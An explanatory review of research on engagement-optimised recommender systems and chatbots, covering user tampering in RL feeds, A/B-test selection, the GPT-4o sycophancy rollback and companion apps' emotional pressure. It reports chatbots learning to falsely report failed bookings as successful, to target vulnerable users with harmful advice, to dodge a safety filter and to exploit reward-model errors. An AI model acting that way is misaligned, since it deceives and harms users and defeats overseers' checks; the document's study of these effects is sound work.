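Whether a feed gains from changing its users depends largely on how far ahead its score looks. Let r₀ be the engagement a recommendation gets now, r₁ the engagement at the next step, and so on. A short-sighted system and a long-horizon system then maximise different things:

short-sighted score = expected value of r₀

long-horizon score = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

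The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later engagement. If γ is 0, the two scores are the same. Engineers usually try to maximise the long-horizon score with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a higher reward.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used a causal diagram to show why the long-horizon system gains from changing the user. One path goes from today's recommendation to the user's recorded response, and then to today's reward. This is how the designers want the system to earn reward.

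The other path goes through the user's actual interests, which the system can't observe. Today's recommendation affects tomorrow's interests, which affect tomorrow's response and so tomorrow's reward. The short-sighted score leaves out tomorrow's reward, so a system that maximises it gains nothing by changing the user's interests. The long-horizon score includes tomorrow's reward, so a system that maximises it gains whenever it shifts the user's interests in a way that increases later engagement.

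The diagram shows interests separately from past clicks because the click record does not capture them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

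"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" defines user tampering as a system influencing its users' interests in order to earn more reward. To identify when a system exploits tampering, the paper compares it with a second system, trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't change users' interests. The first system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something the second would not. Researchers can build such a world in a simulator, but a platform can't create one with its real users.

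### Tampering with simulated readers

To test whether a system would use this path, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained one on five simulated readers. The system showed a reader 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers added a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that seeing a post from the opposing side makes readers more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

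The rule makes it worthwhile to show people posts they dislike. If the system showed the strong-left reader only left-wing posts and the click rate stayed at 40%, it would get 12 clicks. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts (an invented figure) were enough to push the reader to the ceiling. The system would get 0.8 clicks from those eight posts and 16.5 from the other 22, for a total of 17.3.

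The system learned such a strategy. It spent about the first quarter of the sequence identifying which kind of reader it had. It then showed left-wing readers mainly right-wing posts for the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, since it could not usefully polarise them. It used the same strategy on four new readers who were not part of its training.

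A much cruder policy earned about as many clicks. It recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training still settled on the polarising strategy every time they repeated it. The result could also be good news, since a company that knew of the problem might lose little engagement by avoiding it.

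The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find a tampering strategy where one exists. The researchers wrote the rule for how simulated readers polarise, so the result is not evidence about how easily real readers do. They also chose a simple learning method that is guaranteed to reach the best strategy eventually. A real feed picks from millions of items and has limited data on each person, so it may never find such a strategy.

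Most demonstrations of tampering share this weakness. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) also used simulated readers, with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr states that the work does not prove that anyone's feed is manipulating them, or even that existing systems could.

### How an A/B test selects for changed tastes

A company can end up changing its users' tastes even if all its models are short-sighted. In an invented example, item A engages a user with probability 0.6 in every session. Item B engages the user with probability 0.5 the first time and 0.8 after that, because one session is enough for the user to acquire a taste for it.

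| Number of sessions | Expected engagements with A | Expected engagements with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

A short-sighted model compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows A. It makes the same choice at every later session, because a user who never sees B never develops a taste for it. A long-horizon model that gives later sessions equal weight would choose B even if it looked only two sessions ahead.

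Now suppose the company runs an A/B test on two versions of the short-sighted model. The first version predicts new users' preferences correctly and shows them A. The second has learned mostly from people who already like B, so it overestimates how much newcomers will like B and shows it to them. The first version gets more engagement in a one-session test, but the second wins a ten-session test by 7.7 to 6.0. The second version won because it changed what newcomers liked, despite predicting their preferences less accurately, but the company sees only a 28% rise in engagement and launches it.

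Ten sessions is a realistic length, since the launch tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe usually run for one or two weeks and many people open a feed every day. Longer tests helped YouTube and Facebook see the delayed benefits of quality scores, but they also give a version that changes its users more time to gain from the change.

Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection before companies had automated much of it. They call the training of each model the inner loop and the selection among models the outer loop. Their main outer loop was population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

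They tested it with very simple problems, which they call unit tests. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next, so its benefit is delayed, like that of showing item B. The inner loop counts only the current round, so the learner should defect every time. Without an outer loop, ordinary learners almost always did. With population-based training as the outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated. The rewards and the inner loop's short horizon had not changed, but the outer loop had revealed an incentive that the inner loop was supposed to hide.

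Replacing population-based training with a different outer loop also produced cooperation, but only when the new loop added up rewards over more than one round. One short-sighted method cooperated without an outer loop in 10 of 30 runs, from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make this possible. The method tended to repeat its last choice, so the delayed point for one act of cooperation usually arrived while it was cooperating again, and it credited the point to the wrong act. A short horizon therefore does not reliably hide the incentive.

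### Where context swapping worked and failed

As a remedy, Krueger and his co-authors proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step. If a learner gives up reward now for a later benefit, another learner receives that benefit because the first has already been moved.

In the example with items A and B, the company would split its users into two halves and swap them between the versions after every session. Suppose the first version can detect which users have acquired the taste for B and shows them B. It earns 0.6 in the first session and 0.8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 7.8, because every user it receives after the first session has already acquired the taste from the second version. The second version has to introduce both halves to B, at 0.5 each time, and earns only 7.4, so the test no longer rewards the version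 that changes people's tastes.

Context swapping also worked in the unit tests, where it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a small population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and user types that liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training, which here selected for accurate predictions, made accuracy improve faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and their interests changed more overall. Among models that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused more change at the same accuracy. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these effects,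 and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the environment drifting apart, so that behaviour that suits one may not suit another. The same problem can arise with items A and B. If the first version cannot detect which users have acquired the taste for B, it keeps showing A and earns 6.0. The second version still earns 7.4, so it wins the test despite the swapping.

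### A sleep campaign that became training data

Users' tastes can also shift when neither loop has an incentive to change them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a recommender system treats its users' tastes as fixed, although they drift towards whatever it recommends. The more the system repeats what has worked so far instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise its users. In the model this polarisation is a side effect, so making the system optimise only for immediate rewards would not remove it.

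In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed such a feedback loop among real users in a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. They studied a spring 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers in short videos that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

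About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. But late-night use in the campaign group was 14.75% higher than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, when the study ended.

Over those eight weeks, the campaign group's recommendations also contained relatively more games (up 3.9%), anime (2.5%) and sport (1.3%), and fewer videos about books (down 2.4%) and cars (1.8%). Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. The platform was no longer promoting the reminders, so Luo and his co-authors conclude that the recommender system had learned from how people responded during the campaign.

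In their view, the system detected a taste that some users already had. It had been showing them less celebrity-related content than they would have liked, and because it rarely showed them any, it had little data to correct the mistake until the campaign supplied it. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which is outside the short-video feed, or on people who never opened the app at night. Both findings support the idea that the change came through the recommender system.

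The experiment does not rule out that the users themselves changed. People in the campaign group became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, related to celebrities or not. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching of videos to users, but concede that people may have become more attached to the app in general. Some may also have formed a habit of staying up late. Luo and colleagues think habit would have led people to repeat what they already watched, but habit could still explain the late nights even if the system's learning explains the new mix of videos.

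In another test, they expected the largest change in recommendations among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The main effect is surprisingly large. If it came entirely from people who received a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use that week rose by 93% after a video of less than half a minute. For that reason, the experiment is worth repeating on another platform.

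The campaign is still the best evidence here from real users that briefly changing what a feed shows can alter the feed and its use for weeks. It is not evidence that the system was optimising for the change, since people at the platform chose to promote the videos. The study also did not measure whether users were better or worse off.

### How far ahead deployed feeds look

Most public knowledge of long-horizon learning in real feeds comes from papers by the companies' own engineers. *RecoMind* (2025) reports an unusually direct comparison, in which a video streaming platform tested a reinforcement learning system that looked ahead within a session against one that accounted for only the next step. In the experiment, which had 40 million users, people with the system that looked ahead watched 8.85% more videos and had 15.81% more watches of at least ten seconds. These totals don't show whether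 the system chose better videos or made it harder to stop watching.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has used reinforcement learning over a much longer horizon, the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that live-stream revenue rose 38.64% when the company used the method to increase it. On the company's short-video feed, average watch time rose only 0.131% and weekly retention only 0.021%.

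In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how YouTube uses Google's Gemini language models to modify the reinforcement learning model that ranks videos on its watch page. The ranking model estimates the long-term value of a ranking from what users do during a session. The Gemini agents propose changes to this model, write the code, train the new versions and test them on live traffic. They can also rewrite the reward that the ranking model learns from. They run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers, who now supply the initial idea and review the results. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems, including GEARS, AgentX and EvoRec.

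This kind of automated selection resembles the outer loop in the unit tests, where larger populations made hidden incentives more likely to emerge. Nobody has shown that it has favoured models that change YouTube's users. The engineers describe the goal as long-term satisfaction, and user surveys are among the roughly 100 signals available for building the reward. But the engineers do not name the main metrics the agents use to choose a winner, so outsiders cannot tell how much those metrics depend on usage.

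Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, would like to optimise for return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) defines the ideal objective as a discounted sum like the one above, with a reward whenever the user comes back. Return visits are hard to learn from because they are rare, come late, and are difficult to trace to a particular recommendation. The engineers therefore looked for earlier behaviour that predicts when an occasional user will become a regular one, such as saving images or following a long chain of related ones.

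They added predictions of this behaviour to the ranking models for the home feed, search, related images and notifications. Outside the home feed, the baseline models scored only immediate engagement, so a large platform was still using short-sighted ranking. The gains were small. For notifications, weekly users rose by about 0.11%.

Pinterest also deliberately encourages new tastes. When a user engages with something unlike their established interests, the home feed's training gives that example double weight. In a test, the share of weekly users who used Pinterest for at least two purposes rose by 0.18%. Someone who came for recipes and now also plans a garden may be glad of it. The company benefits too, since people with more reasons to visit are more likely to return.

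A change of taste can therefore be both profitable and welcome, so it is hard to know what a safer feed should do. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's incentive to change preferences is different from rewarding it for keeping them fixed. A feed that kept preferences fixed might withhold a good argument because it could change someone's mind. Some researchers have tried to estimate and penalise only the harmful shifts, but they cannot identify those shifts from engagement data. For example, the expected engagement over ten sessions would be 7.7 whether item B were opera or gambling.

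## How chatbots trained on user approval learn to please and mislead

A feed can only choose among items other people have made, but a chatbot composes every answer, so training it on users' reactions can change its tone, advice and account of the facts. Companies have a good reason to train this way, because users often know best whether an answer helped them. But users also like to hear that they are right, and they can't mark down an answer that hides something from them if they never find out.

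The resulting problems are easy to confuse, but they don't always occur together. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or support the user beyond what the facts warrant. Emotional pressure means using feelings such as guilt or curiosity to get the user to stay or give in. Deception means leading the user to believe something false. A chatbot can overpraise a poem without pressing its author to stay, and it can report a failed payment as successful in a neutral tone.

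### How reactions become training data

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company adjusts ChatGPT by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers with several reward signals. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. As in X's feed, the result depends on each signal's weight.

Most answers get no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people give a heart to about one message in a thousand on Meta's AI assistant. Companies therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react to any answer, and use its predictions to train the chatbot.

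Return visits are harder to use, because nobody can trace next week's visit to one answer, but a company can still use them to pick a quicker signal. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted return visits better than thumbs did. When the share of a user's first-day answers that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share that got a thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds.

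Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used continued conversation instead. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on records of whether users kept writing. In its simplest form:

reward = probability that the user replies, given the chatbot's message and the conversation so far

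The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest reward. The chatbot was not retrained. Suppose a user writes that it is getting late, and the chatbot drafts "Sleep well!", which has a 20% chance of a reply, and "Wait, did I ever tell you my secret?", which has a 70% chance. The app sends the second, so the chatbot seems reluctant to end the conversation even though it also drafted a goodnight.

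In live tests, this method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot captivating. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people may also stay longer because their self-control fails, and one cannot tell from session length which is the reason.

Companies can also use engagement to decide which version of a chatbot to release. Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta used predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples, because users' raw reactions were noisy.

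Meta used engagement again at the launch stage. It ran a seven-day A/B test of each publicly released version and judged the version mainly by how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight versions beat the existing one on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in regular use and 19.4% in amount of use.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 71% of users' conversations, an unusually high share, yet people used it 2.9% less. It had also begun to overuse emojis. A reward model only roughly approximates people's reactions, and a chatbot trained hard enough will exploit its errors. Meta now treats very high scores as a warning.

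Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. These changes are not evidence of sycophancy, since a positive reply can be accurate and few people like being preached at. But the launch tests would also have favoured sycophancy if it made people use the characters more.

### Four kinds of simulated conversation

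These companies were trying to raise engagement or approval and weren't looking for manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did look for it, and their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, was the first detailed demonstration that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to manipulate and deceive.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. They trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. They did this for four kinds of conversation.

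| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To report success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
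| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The therapy and politics results are extreme forms of sycophancy. In the advice conversations, the users were undecided, so the chatbot could not just agree with them and instead earned better ratings by changing what they did. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely misbehaved except in some of the advice cases. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

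The booking task is the clearest case of deception. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, so a false report of success earned immediate approval. A real traveller would discover the lie later, but the rating would already be in the training data. Looking further ahead rewarded the recommender systems of Kasirzadeh and Evans for changing users, but it might remove the chatbot's reward for lying. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation better or worse.

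Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

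### The 2% who rewarded harmful answers

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers thought this was especially unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value a difficult truth. So they ran versions in which only a minority of users approved of harmful answers. The background text for these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others suggested that they were independent.

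Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a simplified case where 98% of users approve only of responsible answers and 2% only of harmful ones, a chatbot that always answers responsibly gets 98% approval. One that gives each group the answers it prefers gets 100%, so training on approval favours that behaviour.

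| How the chatbot answers | Share of answers approved |
|---|---|
| Responsibly to everyone | 98% |
| Harmfully to everyone | 2% |
| Harmfully to the 2%, responsibly to the rest | 100% |

Training penalises a chatbot for giving harmful answers to everyone, but rewards it for telling vulnerable users apart from the rest. The company sees approval rise from 98% to 100%, which looks like a small success in personalisation. Williams and colleagues found that the same thing happened when the background text did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so the chatbot could identify them from other cues. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

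When Williams and colleagues let a model trained on such a mix write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They draw no firm conclusion from this. Language models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reach their answers, so these justifications may not be evidence of a plan, in the sense of intent that Carroll and colleagues use.

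It is uncertain how far these results apply to real people. Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would like, just as Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule by which their simulated readers polarised. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the setup for advice on harmful acts unrealistic. They did not train on real people because it would have been costly and possibly unethical. They also tested the targeting of a minority of users only in therapy-style conversations.

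Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a few real users give such feedback. Some people reward validation, and others give their rating before they see the consequences. The booking result does not depend on unusual users, since nearly everyone is pleased to hear that a booking went through. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' approval produced models that misled real people about factual and coding questions.

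### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a widely used chatbot concerns sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

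The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

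OpenAI's tests before launch gave mostly good news:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, which tracked ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", though their main concern was its tone and style.

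OpenAI went ahead with the launch because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test that measures approval is badly suited to catching sycophancy, because people tend to approve of sycophantic answers. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

OpenAI's account does not establish how much the ratings contributed. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison with the same update without the new signal. The account does show that unintended sycophancy could pass the company's normal checks and reach the public. OpenAI also knew about the general risk, since its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

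### Hearts that taught a chatbot to say goodbye

Which reaction a company rewards makes a large difference. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The first had no reward for heart reactions, the second had a small one, and the third had a larger one. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from users of Meta's assistant.

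The small reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the larger one raised it by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The answers became more cheerful, and the increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it would do little to discourage warm but untrue answers.

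Training on approval made the chatbot friendlier but also more likely to end conversations. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger reward, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

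### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with each chatbot and then sent a preset farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

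In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, had none. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back.

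De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
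| "You're leaving already?", with a complaint that they had only just met | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user had not given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or to object, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which the person kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. In another experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

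The effects lasted a minute or two, and the participants were being paid to talk to a chatbot that was new to them. The comparison may also exaggerate how much of the effect is manipulation. Someone who hears "one more thing" will naturally ask what it is, while a neutral farewell gives them nothing to respond to. A useful reminder about tomorrow's appointment might also have kept people talking for a while.

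A separate experiment with 1,137 people measured how such replies could harm a company. The needy and coercive messages made people more inclined to abandon the app and to warn others about it. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on either. A company that selected replies by engagement alone would therefore choose the curiosity hook, and complaints would be unlikely to make it stop.

It is unclear why the real apps replied this way. Developers may have written instructions to keep users talking, or training on continued conversation may have favoured such messages. On some of the apps users create the characters, and some may have made their companions possessive on purpose. Chai published a method for choosing the replies most likely to continue a conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, which weakens the case for training as the cause. But the audit came about two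 years after Chai's paper, and the company may have changed its methods by then.

Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that people who used the app for companionship had lower well-being (a regression coefficient of −0.48), and that the association was stronger among those who used it more or confided in it more. Light use for entertainment, curiosity or practical tasks was not associated with lower well-being.

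The study does not establish that the app, or the way it was trained, made anyone lonelier. SmarterArticles treats the result as evidence of harm, but unhappiness could also lead people to seek out a companion. People with fewer friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use the app for companionship.

A company could badly misjudge how people use its chatbot. In a study of Character.AI users, only 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Hundreds of participants also shared their conversations, and more than 80% of those sessions centred on emotional or social support. Users who ask for support and approve when they receive it are in much the same position as the simulated users in therapy-style conversations.

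### When sycophantic advice brought people closer together

If a chatbot supports whatever each user already thinks, people with opposing views should move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision problems, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and judging an economic policy.

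Each participant faced ten of the problems and first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked for a few minutes with a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or talked with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people's decisions closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 SD apart, and talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. Answers to problems with a correct solution also became 0.12 SD more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

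The more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% of its considerations on the user's side, left the gap about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore influenced people, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed this influence.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose the information points to giving a stranger $1.00, but the chatbot suggests $1.50 because the user leans towards generosity. A user who expects a slant of 50 cents subtracts it and arrives at $1.00, while one who expects no slant gives too much. This would explain why the benefit disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, whose slant was larger than people were used to. It also fits the finding that people who rarely use AI moved less towards the other side. However, the evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational.

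These results are good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot doesn't always make people more extreme. They are less informative about the situations in which OpenAI's update caused concern. The participants had little personal stake in most of the problems and talked for about three minutes on average, whereas someone angry at a friend may return to the same chatbot for weeks. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves cite research in which an AI instructed to be sycophantic left people less willing to repair a conflict than one instructed not to be.

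### Whether companies and users push sycophancy up

In the same study, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophancy is increasing by sending opening messages for the 30 problems to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but nearly three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. There has been no significant trend since 2024. The test covers only first replies to set problems, so it could miss sycophancy that builds over a long conversation or depends on what a chatbot remembers about the user.

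Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that companies may already supply about as much agreement as users like.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, in which users liked the more sycophantic model. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and users may have liked the better memory or fresher data. Conlon and Schwardmann changed only the chatbot's instructions about sycophancy, so their comparison better isolates its effect, although it covers a narrower kind of conversation. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, which shows that a company can have reasons to reduce sycophancy even after good test results.

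Users also differ in whether they want flattery from a chatbot. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating and had worked out ways to suppress it, such as telling the chatbot to play a critic. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness, wanted affirmation and said it helped them. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, so the study does not show how common either group is.

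Disliking flattery also does little to protect people who don't notice it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy and commercial bias, but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour. Most resisted the tactics they recognised as deceptive, while a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them for being comforting, convenient or entertaining.

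Average demand for sycophancy may be a poor guide to what a personalised chatbot will learn, because its level of sycophancy can vary by user. If training teaches the chatbot to be blunt with people who want criticism and to agree with people who want constant reassurance, approval will rise in both groups, even if the average level of sycophancy stays the same.

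## How creators and advertisers adapt to what ranking systems reward

Ranking systems adjust feeds to users' behaviour, and the people who supply the content adapt to what those systems promote. Video makers, publishers, political parties and advertisers can all see which of their posts reach a large audience, and they make more of that kind. As a result, a platform can fill with clickbait even if the company running it never asked for any.

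The process works as a loop. Suppose a feed ranks posts partly by their predicted number of comments. Posts that start arguments get a lot of comments, so the feed shows them to more people. Other producers notice and start arguments of their own. The feed then has more arguments to rank, and engineers retrain the prediction model on records that contain more examples of users joining in. Producers don't need to know how the ranking works, because they can copy whatever did well last week.

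### A model of clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, treat the producers' part of this loop as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much to invest in quality and how many tricks to add, such as a sensational headline or an insulting tone. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. In the simplest version:

engagement = quality + tricks

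benefit to the user = baseline + quality − tricks/tolerance

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

The baseline is what a user gains from an item made with no effort, compared with doing something else. Tolerance measures how well the user puts up with tricks. Because γ is below 1, tricks cost creators less than quality does. Users refuse any item that would leave them worse off than staying away, and the platform shows each user the most engaging item they would accept. A creator earns 1 for being chosen, minus the cost of the item.

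In an invented example, all users are alike, with a baseline of 1 and a tolerance of 1, and tricks are free.

1. If the platform recommends items at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances. Everyone posts effortless items without tricks, and each user gains 1.
2. If the platform ranks by engagement, an effortless item scores 0. A rival who adds 1 unit of tricks scores 1 and wins. The user's gain falls to 0, which is just enough for the user to accept the item.
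3. Another creator wants to beat that score but can't add more tricks without losing the users. This creator invests 0.3 in quality, which makes room for 0.3 more tricks. The item scores 0.3 + 1.3 = 1.6, and the user gains 1 + 0.3 − 1.3 = 0.

When creators invest further in quality, they use up each improvement by adding tricks, so users gain nothing even though the items are better made than under random recommendations. Immorlica and her co-authors prove that when users are all of one type and have a positive baseline, they are always worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendations, even when tricks take effort. If the baseline is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either system.

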